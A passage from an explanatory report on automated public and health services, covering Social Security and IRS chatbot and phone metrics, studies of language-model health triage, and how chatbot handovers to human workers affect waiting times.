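A call counted as "handled" may also have given the caller no help. The automated system includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. The agency counts a call in this system as abandoned only if the caller hangs up before giving a response or completing a task. Someone who asks a question, hears an irrelevant answer and hangs up may therefore count as served.

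The auditors report that automation grew from about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 to almost 2.9 million in fiscal 2025. But in its letter to Collins, the agency reported nearly a million self-service calls a month on the same line in early fiscal 2024 and, after correcting its counting, 1.9 million two years later. By the agency's figures, automation roughly doubled over those two years.

### A wait that counts as zero

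The SSA's main measure of waiting is the average speed of answer, which was 15 minutes for the year. The system offers a callback if the expected wait is over five minutes, and a caller who accepts the first offer is counted as waiting zero minutes. Most people who reached staff did so through a callback. The agency called back 23.8 million callers, after an average of 108.6 minutes, while 9.3 million stayed on the line.

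Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* gives an average of 59 minutes for those who held. That is probably a little high because it appears to weight every month equally, as Nextgov's 15.9 minutes for the speed of answer does. Working backwards from the official 15 minutes gives a lower figure. If 33.1 million people waited 15 minutes on average and 23.8 million of them counted as zero, the other 9.3 million must have averaged about 53 minutes. The average for everyone who reached staff is then:

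(9.3 million × 53 + 23.8 million × 108.6) / 33.1 million ≈ 93 minutes

Using Nextgov's 59 minutes instead gives 95. Either way, people waited about six times as long as the published measure suggests.

Waiting for a callback is easier than waiting on hold, since people can do other things if they keep the phone nearby. It is still a burden, especially for someone who has borrowed the phone. Even if each minute of waiting for a callback is only a quarter as unpleasant as a minute on hold, the average wait is equivalent to about 35 minutes on hold, more than twice the published figure.

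The same method works for single months. In the table, dividing the speed of answer by the average hold gives the approximate share of callers who waited on hold. The last column combines their waits with those of people who got a callback.

| Month | Speed of answer | Average hold | Average callback wait | Estimated wait for all who reached staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes | 109 minutes | 95 minutes |
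| January 2025 | 30 minutes | 100 minutes | 152 minutes | 137 minutes |
| September 2025 | 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 62 minutes | 46 minutes |

A draft of the inspector general's audit included a similar figure, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Common Dreams. This "total wait time" averaged from 46 minutes to over two hours in 2025, but the Post reported that it "was deleted from the draft after the agency reviewed it". The estimates for January and September match that range, so the audit still contains enough data to roughly reconstruct the deleted figures.

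### The agency's case

In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the Social Security Administration emphasised the auditors' conclusion that its published figures were accurate and its phone service had improved. Both points are correct. The auditors recalculated the measures from the phone system's data, using the agency's own definitions, and got the same results.

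However, the same press release says that the "average wait time" fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September. The agency calculated these figures correctly, but they are speeds of answer, and calling them wait times is misleading. A caller would reasonably understand "wait time" to mean the time until someone helps her, which fell from about 137 minutes to 46 by the estimates above.

Both measures improved substantially. From January to September, the speed of answer fell by 76% and the estimated overall wait by 66%. Measured from October, before the winter peak, they fell by about 45% and 51%. An official who watched only the speed of answer would have correctly seen that service was improving but badly misjudged how long people were waiting.

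Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* puts the speed of answer at 27.6 minutes in fiscal 2024 and 15 minutes in fiscal 2025. But Romig and O'Connor (2026) note in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* that the agency introduced the callback option in 2024. So part of the drop could come from more callers being counted as waiting zero minutes. The audit gives no hold or callback times for 2024 that would show how much.

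Service has probably continued to improve since the audit. From October 2025 to April 2026, staff on the national line served 22.9 million callers, up from 17.5 million in the same months a year earlier. The agency's answer rate rose from 48% to 75%. But about 12 million of the 48 million calls were not counted as served by staff or automation.

The speed of answer averaged 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). For July, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported 0.6 minutes and no busy signals. Queues that month may rarely have been long enough for the system to offer callbacks, in which case almost everyone got through at once. But the average would also be very low if queues were still long at busy times and nearly everyone accepted a callback. The average callback wait would show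 which explanation is right, but the agency stopped publishing it regularly in 2025.

KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers the phone wait times posted on the agency's website were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. That concern is reasonable if callers can get the same help online immediately. But people who can't get help through the website can use a published wait time to decide when to phone, and hiding it doesn't shorten the wait.

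The Social Security Administration (2026) also says that 90% of calls are now "resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks". A callback puts the caller in touch with a worker, who may or may not solve the problem.

### Who answered the phones

The national line lost about 13% of its staff between October 2024 and June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office workers a day to answer its calls, and the time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. The chatbot had been answering calls since April, so the extra workers probably account for most of that drop. The earlier fall, from 30 minutes in January to 12 in May, happened while the line was losing staff. Easing demand probably helped, since a new law affecting more than three million beneficiaries had caused a surge of calls from January to March.

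Field office workers do not do their usual jobs on the days they answer the national line. The auditors did not examine how this affected the offices. Romig and O'Connor of the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argue that the shorter waits came at the expense of other services. They report that in August 2025 most retirees and survivors who wanted to apply for benefits waited more than a month to be seen. The number of people waiting for a disability hearing rose by more than 73,000 in about a year, to nearly 344,000.

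The agency's letter to Collins supports part of this argument. Field office staff answered 20% fewer calls from October 2025 to April 2026 than two years earlier. But staff answered 12% more calls across field offices and the national line combined, so the agency did more than move callers from one queue to another. Visitors to field offices waited 21 minutes instead of 30, and the backlog at the centres that process payments was 22% smaller than a year earlier. Critics in *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, say the agency is shifting bottlenecks around. That seems too strong for phone service, though it may be true of disability hearings.

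### The callers nobody asked

After speaking to an SSA worker, a caller can take a survey. In fiscal 2025, 87% of those who answered the relevant question said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation or gave up in the queue never got this survey. The 87% figure therefore covers some of the 33 million calls that reached staff and none of the other 61 million. The agency collects opinions on its automated service through a general form on its website, which callers without internet access are unlikely to fill in.

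There is little outside evidence on the chatbot, and most of it is unfavourable. AARP, which represents older Americans, phoned it about 25 times in an informal test. The bot couldn't answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a separate programme for people with very little money. When AARP asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot first gave general advice to visit the website.

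Kristen Dama, a lawyer at a Philadelphia legal aid organisation, told AARP about a client who asked the SSA's bot whether the agency had processed her challenge to an overpayment. The bot gave her information about a retirement programme for railway workers. Dama also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, although some clients didn't know what to ask it and it disconnected others once it treated their question as answered.

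Former officials told KFF Health News that the agency had tested such a bot under the previous administration but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the chief information officer, had wanted to clean up the bot's policy information before releasing it. Better data and a better model could fix many of the wrong answers, but the bot would also need access to a caller's file to check whether a particular worker had processed an appeal.

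### Chats with the tax agency

Bisignano also runs the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and a second group of auditors found that it knew even less about its results. These auditors, from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the chats offered to people who owe tax or have not filed a return. Taxpayers first reach a chatbot that gives prewritten answers and does not use generative AI, and they can then ask for a human worker.

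At the end of each human chat, the worker picks a code. One of the options is "resolved or deflected", which covers both a taxpayer who got an answer and one whom the worker referred to another part of the IRS. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the records for February 2023 to December 2024 put only 46% of chats under this code. The auditors classed the other 54% as unresolved:

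| Result | Number of chats | Share of all chats |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 | 46% |
| Taxpayer left before reaching a worker | 136,838 | 22% |
| One side left or lost the connection | 127,288 | 20% |
| Worker told the taxpayer to phone | 81,377 | 13% |

When the IRS analyses its performance, it excludes people who left before reaching a worker. Excluding them lowers the unresolved share to 42%. This makes some sense for judging the workers, who never saw those taxpayers, but not for judging the service. The number of people who left before reaching a worker tripled from 2023 to 2024, although the 2023 records lack January.

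These figures are all rough because the data are poor. Workers sometimes chose several codes for one chat, or none, and the reports contain 22,628 more codes than chats. One record shows a worker handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. The IRS thinks the software miscalculates the length of chats, possibly because workers forget to close them. An internal document nevertheless credited chatbots with reducing phone calls, and the IRS made the live chat permanent in June 2025 without evaluating it.

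TIGTA also tested the bot and found that 29 of 206 paths through its menus led to a response that needed improvement, such as a broken link. Typing a question worked much worse. For 44 of 53 terms, including "debit card", the bot either failed to recognise the term or gave an inadequate reply, and for some it returned computer code. A taxpayer could therefore get along fairly well if she already knew the agency's categories, but usually not if she described her problem in her own words. This left the work of learning those categories to the people least able to do it. The Spanish version had no search box.

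When a chatbot session ended without a transfer to a worker, taxpayers saw two questions about whether the information had helped, followed by the message, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." IRS officials admitted to the auditors that they did not collect or review the answers. The live chat had not offered a survey since September 2022.

The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had already corrected the broken links and inadequate answers. A modern language model would also easily handle "debit card". But the auditors' other findings concern record-keeping and staffing, and even with a better model, the IRS would still have a code that counts a referral as a solution.

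The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers from inside the IRS, has criticised the agency's phone statistics for a similar reason. The IRS's main measure, called level of service, covers only certain callers who are trying to reach an employee, so it can be high even when employees answer a much smaller share of all calls.

### What disability claimants run into

People applying for disability benefits often need to ask about a particular document or decision, so a general answer does little to help them. From July to September 2025, Savin, Freitag and Borus (2026) interviewed 52 lawyers and benefits specialists for *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*. The interviewees' 32 organisations represent over 8,000 disability claimants. Every interviewee reported that the SSA's customer service had deteriorated since early 2025. Over the same months, the speed of answer, a measure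 of waiting time, was falling.

One reason is that the new phone system often sent calls for one field office to a less busy one, where staff could see only part of the claimant's file. A benefits specialist said it had become easy to reach a human, but added, "They just can't help you." One lawyer held for 45 minutes to an hour before learning that she had reached the wrong office, which couldn't help her. The office she had meant to call was no longer taking calls that day. The agency later gave staff access to claims from other offices, but some interviewees said problems remained.

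According to those interviewed, the following groups had the most trouble:

- People with speech or hearing disabilities, because the phone bot often couldn't understand them. Representatives learned which word to repeat to get past it, but a first-time caller wouldn't know that.
- People with psychiatric or cognitive disabilities, who found it hard to follow the steps or gave up in distress. Two clients with chronic suicidal thoughts told a specialist they would stop trying to get benefits.
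- People without a stable home, who often had prepaid phones with few minutes. Some also failed the website's identity check because they couldn't remember all their past addresses.
- Older people and others unused to computers. A lawyer spent 40 minutes trying to help one man photograph his driving licence for an online account, without success.
- Immigrant families, some of whom feared that the agency would share their data with immigration authorities.

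These accounts come from representatives rather than claimants, and the researchers found most of the representatives through email lists for benefits advocates. People with simple requests who got a replacement card in two minutes would not appear in the study. The study also predates the agency's improvements in 2026. But Savin and colleagues point out that claimants without a representative probably had an even harder time.

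The representatives did praise some of the new technology, including callbacks, estimated waiting times and an online system that showed them the status of a client's case without a phone call. Several said the public website would be more useful if they could use it on a client's behalf. The same digital service can thus save time for a trained professional and create more work for her client.

Human help makes the clearest measured difference for claimants. The SOAR programme trains caseworkers to prepare disability applications for people who are homeless or close to it. Savin and colleagues report that the SSA approves 65% of initial applications made with SOAR's help, compared with 31% of those made without assistance, and that decisions come over two months sooner on average. SOAR's clients may have stronger cases than other applicants, so the programme probably accounts for only part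 of the gap. In August 2025 the federal government eliminated the national centre that trained the caseworkers.

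## Why can an accurate triage tool still fail its patients?

A claimant who gets a wrong answer from a benefits office usually has time to try again, but a patient with bleeding around the brain may not. Health services therefore use triage, sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage is telling someone who needs urgent care to wait, and over-triage is sending someone to urgent care who doesn't need it. A tool can make few errors overall and still under-triage too many patients. It can also give correct advice that the patient doesn't follow.

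### Fifty urgent patients in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people ask a health service for help, and 50 of them need urgent care. The table compares three invented tools.

| | Tells everyone to wait | Ordinary tool | Cautious tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients sent to urgent care | 0 | 30 | 48 |
| Urgent patients told to wait (under-triage) | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| Other patients sent to urgent care (over-triage) | 0 | 20 | 150 |
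| Other patients told to wait | 950 | 930 | 800 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 96% | 84.8% |

The ordinary tool is right about 96% of patients but misses 40% of the urgent ones. Overall accuracy hides this because only 5% of patients are urgent, so a tool that told everyone to wait would still score 95%. The cautious tool has the lowest accuracy but misses only two urgent patients. With it, 198 people go to urgent care instead of 50, and about three-quarters of the 198 didn't need to go.

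The cautious tool avoids 18 missed cases but adds 130 unnecessary visits. It is the better choice if a missed case does more than about seven times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, which seems likely for something like a heart attack. However, unnecessary visits do more harm once they fill the emergency department and delay care for seriously ill people.

### Chatbots and written cases

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a clinician. These people are using the chatbot for triage, whether or not its developer intended that.

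OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. Where the doctors had agreed on a single right answer, it did best on cases of intermediate urgency, choosing correctly for 93% of patients who should see a doctor within weeks. It recommended seeing a doctor for 65% of those who could have stayed at home. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital.

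That 52% comes from only two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies. The test shows a weakness with patients who seem stable but could quickly get worse, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

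The result also depends on how the model has to answer. Ramaswamy's test required a single letter from A to D and allowed no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original format, the models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies. When they answered in their own words, they under-triaged 50%. But all of those errors were advice to see someone the same day, which the four-point scale counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of the answers also made going to hospital depend on something the patient had to check or report.

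In a separate part of the study, which used newly written cases, the effect was reversed. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 of its free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose from lettered options. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reasonably conclude that a single headline error rate is unreliable. Still, "see someone today" could be bad advice for a person who is struggling to breathe and books an evening appointment.

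Newer models still have this problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three underestimated how urgently some patients needed care, particularly in acute cases.

Having a model follow nursing guidelines can make triage more accurate. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system in which the model selects the guideline that telephone nurses would use and works through its questions. The first "yes" determines the level of care, so the model never judges urgency itself. The system chose correctly in 95% of cases, compared with 47% for a model working without the guidelines. On a set of 50 scenarios, it over-triaged at most 2%, while the unguided models over-triaged up to 50%. But it worked from intake notes, so someone had already found out what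 was wrong and written it down.

### The same models with and without people

Real patients have to supply the facts themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference that makes. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 people in the UK to respond to medical scenarios as if they were ill at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Participants chose one of five levels, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

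The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%.

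All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone also chose the wrong level of care in more than 40% of cases, so better communication would have been only a partial solution.

### Where the help was lost

The conversations show roughly where the models' knowledge went missing. The middle figure below is the average for the three models.

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
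|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 95% |
| The model mentions one while talking to the participant | 69% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the model made a useful suggestion, and by at least 34 more afterwards. Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

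Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Doctors question patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. The models sometimes asked questions too, but not reliably enough to fill the gaps. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause.

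Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two participants described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain in similar words, and one received the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room.

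People also ignored good advice in the randomised trial *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. They judged a case before and after using either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom app that leads users through questions. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. Even with Ada, people who started with the wrong answer switched only 37% of the time when the app gave them the right one. This reluctance to switch helped when Ada was wrong, since 21 of the 29 people who had started with the right answer kept it.

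Bean's participants were not actually ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more. Having an AI play the patients does not solve this problem. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the AI chose the right level of care 57% of the time, and its results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. The AI-played customers in ServiceBench, the complaints test, may also be easier to help than real customers.

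### Have newer systems narrowed the gap?

Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* argues that research on newer versions suggests the same problems remain. That seems too pessimistic about one of those problems, getting the necessary information from the patient.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. The researchers checked whether the user's actual diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. On average, the versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate. The versions differed in their instructions, so better interviewing improved accuracy without a more advanced model.

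The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions. Only 1,228 users reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and the comparison with clinicians covered 517 of them. More importantly, the study did not measure whether people chose the right level of care, and a list of five possible diagnoses is the kind of answer that Bean's participants had trouble using.

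People seem to like being asked questions about their health. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two Google chatbots, an ordinary one and one trained to ask for more details. They rated the second as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, people valued the chatbot's questions even when those questions delayed the answer by several turns. But these ratings of the conversation do not show that anyone made a better decision.

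Trials with patients in clinics are only beginning. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians supervised every conversation. They never had to end one early under the safety rules, but they stepped in to correct or expand on up to six. The researchers did not compare the chatbot with anything else, and Google's parent company paid for the study. Zero safety stops among 98 patients is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 100, which would matter for a service where only 5 in 100 patients are urgent.

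A larger test of the public's decisions ended in July 2025, but the registry record that Syfrah (2025) reproduces contains no results. The trial had a target of 6,360 people in China, who judged a case before and after using either the AI model DeepSeek or a search engine.

The gap has therefore probably narrowed when the chatbot leads the interview. It is much less clear that patients have become better at acting on what it tells them, the step where Bean's participants lost the most.

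### Online triage in English general practice

In England, most people seeking non-emergency care start with a general practitioner (GP), and many practices now ask them to fill in an online form. *Implementing Accurx for Total Triage Enhancing Care Navigation and Patient Experience* (Mittal, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) describes "total triage", in which a practice assesses every request remotely before offering an appointment. Often the software only collects the information, and a member of staff decides how to handle the request. *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice* reports that this could be a receptionist, a pharmacist, a nurse or a GP, depending on the practice.

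The phone queue that online forms replace can be very bad. In *English general practice in a period of change*, a patient reported spending 4 hours and 15 minutes on the phone before reaching reception, then being told that no telephone appointments were left. Another complained that the online form "invariably tells me to go to A and E" (the emergency department) when this wasn't necessary. That patient may sometimes have been wrong, but people will learn to ignore a form that sends them to A and E unnecessarily often enough.

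Evidence on staff workload is mixed. *The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK*, a review that includes triage by phone, cites seven studies in which GPs' workload fell, but lists longer overall contact time among the drawbacks. Both can happen at once if nurses take over work from GPs.

Triage saves staff time only if it settles enough requests without an appointment. Suppose an appointment takes ten minutes and assessing a request takes four. Triage then saves time only if more than 40% of requests need no appointment. If a form collects the history so well that a clinician can assess the request in one minute, the threshold falls to 10%. This is a good argument for automating the questions, but the calculation leaves out the time patients spend answering them.

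The same review cites nine studies that found high patient satisfaction, but satisfaction among patients who complete triage doesn't show that it works for those who never start. One patient in the English study said the thought of battling through the system meant they would "just put up with any ailments". A practice can't count such people from its own records because they never submit a form.

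People who can't use the form need another way to reach the practice. *Choreographing Triage* describes an inner-city practice that used a whiteboard in front of reception to tell anyone who walked in that it now used online triage. Some practices have receptionists ask the questions, which solves the problem if someone answers the phone. But staff in the hybrid practices reasonably worried that without any triage, vulnerable patients would be overlooked among the many requests.

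Nurses also miss information when patients write instead of calling. Swedish nurses who moved to text-based triage said they had lost their "clinical ear", the ability to judge urgency from a caller's tone, breathing or hesitation, according to *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*. This loss is probably worst for patients who find it hard to describe their symptoms in writing.

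### What patients want besides the right category

Ramaswamy's test included a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in every version of the case, which the doctors considered acceptable. When the case described only his symptoms, a message with the number of a crisis line, where he could talk to someone that night, appeared all 16 times. When the researchers added normal blood test results, the message never appeared, although the advice about when to see a doctor was the same.

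Patients also need to know what to do next. *CARE-Bench* describes chatbot answers that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Each part may be correct, but the patient still has to work out which one applies to her. A clearer answer would recommend one action, with a time frame, and list the changes that should make her seek help sooner. Listing those changes, which doctors call safety-netting, is especially important for illnesses like asthma, where the right triage category can change within an hour.

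Reassurance also has value when it is justified. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which patients were less uncertain after using an AI symptom checker and used health services more appropriately. Less uncertainty is good only if patients also seek appropriate care, since GPT-4o's reassuring answer about the headache could have been fatal.

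An explanation helps the patient judge whether the advice fits her case. If a chatbot says she can stay at home because she has no fever, but she hasn't taken her temperature, she can correct it. A patient who receives only a triage category can't notice the mistake. She may also reject good advice because she can't see the reason for it, as many of Ada's users did.

Developers are starting to measure more than a triage tool's accuracy. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes scoring these tools on which questions they ask, how clearly they speak to patients, whether they follow up on worrying answers, and how well they summarize the case for a clinician. A good summary could save the patient from explaining everything again.

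### When the alternative is a long queue

A flawed tool can still be much better than what patients have now. Suppose the 1,000 patients in the first example would otherwise see a doctor in the order they called, with a three-day wait. The ordinary tool finds 30 of the 50 urgent patients and gets those 30 seen today. If the 20 it misses keep their place, they wait only slightly longer, because 50 people have moved ahead of them.

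If the tool instead closes requests it classifies as non-urgent, those 20 patients go home with false reassurance and no appointment. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, but closing requests removes the doctor who might have caught its mistake. A health service with a long queue therefore has a strong case for using triage tools to move patients forward, but a much weaker one for using them to turn patients away.

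People also make mistakes in triage. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real cases that health services had triaged wrongly, and it was accurate in 91% of them. This suggests that the checker and human staff make different mistakes, so using both could catch more urgent patients than either alone. It doesn't prove that the checker is better than a nurse, since it might fail on cases that nurses get right.

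When people have no clinician to ask, it is fair to compare a triage tool with their own judgement. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, found average accuracy of 47% to 62% for laypeople and 58% to 70% for language models. Symptom apps ranged from 26% to 88%, so the choice of app matters a lot. The language models' advantage is small, and it disappeared when Bean's participants used the models themselves.

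Access to good advice may not be enough, even for trained staff. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a trial in Kenya in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without an AI assistant. The assistant appeared safe, but treatment failed for about 2% of patients in both groups. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also provides little evidence about patients who can't reach a clinic at all.

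## When should a person be able to reach a human?

Most operators that use an assistant also keep some human workers, and many make recipients try the assistant first. This can save time on average even if the assistant often fails. But the recipients it doesn't help wait longer than they would have without it, and they tend to have harder problems.

### The average wait and the longest wait

Suppose a bot takes b minutes and solves a share p of problems. Everyone else goes on to a worker, which takes h minutes, counting both the queue and the conversation. Someone who tries the bot first can expect to spend:

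b + (1 − p)h

Going straight to a worker takes h minutes, so the bot saves time on average if p is greater than b/h.

If the bot takes four minutes and a worker takes ten, the bot has to solve more than 40% of problems to save time on average. A bot that solves 60% brings the average down to 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 8 minutes, but six people in ten finish in four minutes and the other four spend 14 minutes.

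The formula depends on the share of problems the bot solves, which an operator may not know. If a bot closes 60% of chats but solves only 45% of problems, as the shop's assistant did in the earlier example, the average rises to 9.5 minutes once everyone it failed has seen a worker, so the bot saves almost no time.

The chance of success also depends on the request. The customer with the missing refund had already read the policy, so she had good reason to think a bot would not help her. If the bot had a 20% chance of helping, trying it first would take her 12 minutes on average, and she would do better to skip it. At midnight, with the phone line closed for another eight hours, the bot would be worth trying even with a 1% chance.

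### Why people avoid a bot that might save them time

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent contact with a chatbot or a human worker. Nearly 80% of the chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who dealt with a person. But the chatbots solved only 34% to 42% of problems, compared with 79% to 87% for the workers. At those rates, trying a chatbot first for four minutes saves time on average only if getting help from a person takes more than about 10 to 12 minutes. These figures are rough because they rely on memory and people may take different problems to chatbots and workers.

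The researchers ran experiments to find out whether people choose the faster route. In the main experiment, 597 people chose repeatedly between a queue for a worker who always solved the problem and a bot that was available at once but might fail. If the bot failed, they had to queue for a worker. Participants knew the bot's chance of success and the length of each step. Three of each person's 33 choices then took place in real time, so anyone who picked a slow route had to wait through it.

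People used the bot more when it was faster or more reliable, but less than they would have if they had cared only about saving time. To find out why, the researchers removed the possible reasons one at a time. In the simplest version, neither route had a label, nothing was uncertain, and one route had an extra stage. Someone who cared only about time would have picked that route in about 5.5 of every 11 choices. People picked it 4.47 times when the steps lasted about 20 seconds and 4.32 times when they lasted about 40, so they disliked being passed from one stage to the next even when they knew exactly what would happen.

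Uncertainty about whether the first stage would work put more people off. Calling that stage a chatbot made a statistically significant difference only with the longer waits. In a separate test, 100 people chose between two routes that differed only in whether a bot or a person handled the first stage, which had a 50% chance of success in both. The bot route was chosen by 51 people and the other by 49.

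Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance "gatekeeper aversion". Much of it would apply equally to a human receptionist who can handle only some requests. Dislike of the machine contributed less, though its effect grew when the experiment became more realistic. Use of the bot fell by another 7 percentage points when research assistants played the workers in a live chat.

Avoiding the bot can be sensible for a person with a 12-minute break, who may prefer a guaranteed ten minutes to a gamble between four and 14. Real customers also face a worse gamble than the participants did, because they don't know the odds and can't be sure that the bot will ever pass them on to a human. But how people respond to waits of less than two minutes in a paid online study may be a poor guide to how someone whose card has stopped working would respond.

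### Persuading people to try the bot

Two remedies partly worked. Showing people the average total time for each route raised use of the bot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long, but had no clear effect when they were short. Having the bot say when it couldn't solve a problem, instead of always suggesting something, helped only when waits were short, raising use by five to ten percentage points for many of the choices in which the bot saved time.

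The researchers also used a mathematical model to test a third remedy, a slightly shorter queue for people the bot had failed to help. Cutting their wait to 90% of everyone else's reduced the estimated staffing cost by 11.5% to 14.7%, more than either of the other remedies did. All three together reduced it by up to 19.7%. The experiments did not test the shorter queue with customers, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how they would respond.

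These savings go to the operator. Recipients also gain if the bot is faster for them, but an average time can mislead the people it is meant to persuade. "About 8 minutes" is the correct average for the earlier example, but it doesn't prepare anyone for the 14 minutes it can take. A fairer message would be "usually 4 minutes, or about 14 if you need a person".

Operators can also lose money by misjudging how customers will behave. The published version of the study, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, argues that a company that ignores customers' reluctance to use chatbots can choose the wrong mix of technology and staff. It might cut staff, expecting customers to choose the chatbot because it is faster, then find that many still queue for a person.

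### What makes a handover work

Several features of the handover determine how much time people lose when the bot fails. The table is based on the same invented figures and the assumption that at least four of the ten minutes with a worker are spent in the queue.

| Design | Bot solves the problem (6 in 10) | Bot fails (4 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
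| Bot first, then the back of the queue | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Bot hands over after one minute if it can't help | 4 | 11 | 6.8 |
| Worker gets the record, which saves two minutes | 4 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Customer keeps her place in the queue while she tries the bot | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |

The last design is attractive because nobody loses time by trying the bot. People whose problems it solves simply drop out of the queue.

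Handing customers over early matters for their mood as well as their time, since Alibaba's late, emotional escalations had the largest drop in ratings. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 US adults from Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. More than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes. If people do as they say, a bot that takes four minutes would be too slow for many of them.

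Handing over early makes more work for the staff if the bot gives up on problems it could have solved. Suppose that out of every 100 customers, it passes on ten whom it could have helped, also after one minute. The average wait is then 7.5 minutes, still less than eight, but the workers get 50 calls instead of 40. Customers would probably accept that trade, but an operator that tracks containment would not.

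The bot also can't wait for people to ask for a human. The refund customer never did, and neither did the participant whom GPT-4o told to rest in a dark room, because he couldn't tell from the answer that it was wrong. For problems like these, the system has to bring in a human based on something it can check, such as an overdue refund or a symptom that could be an emergency.

Other people ask for a human but struggle to make themselves understood. More than half of the people in Parloa's poll said they had tried to get around a bot, and 44% of those had yelled "human" or "person" at it. When the route to a human is hidden, people who know how to find it have an advantage, as claimants' lawyers had over first-time callers with the Social Security phone bot.

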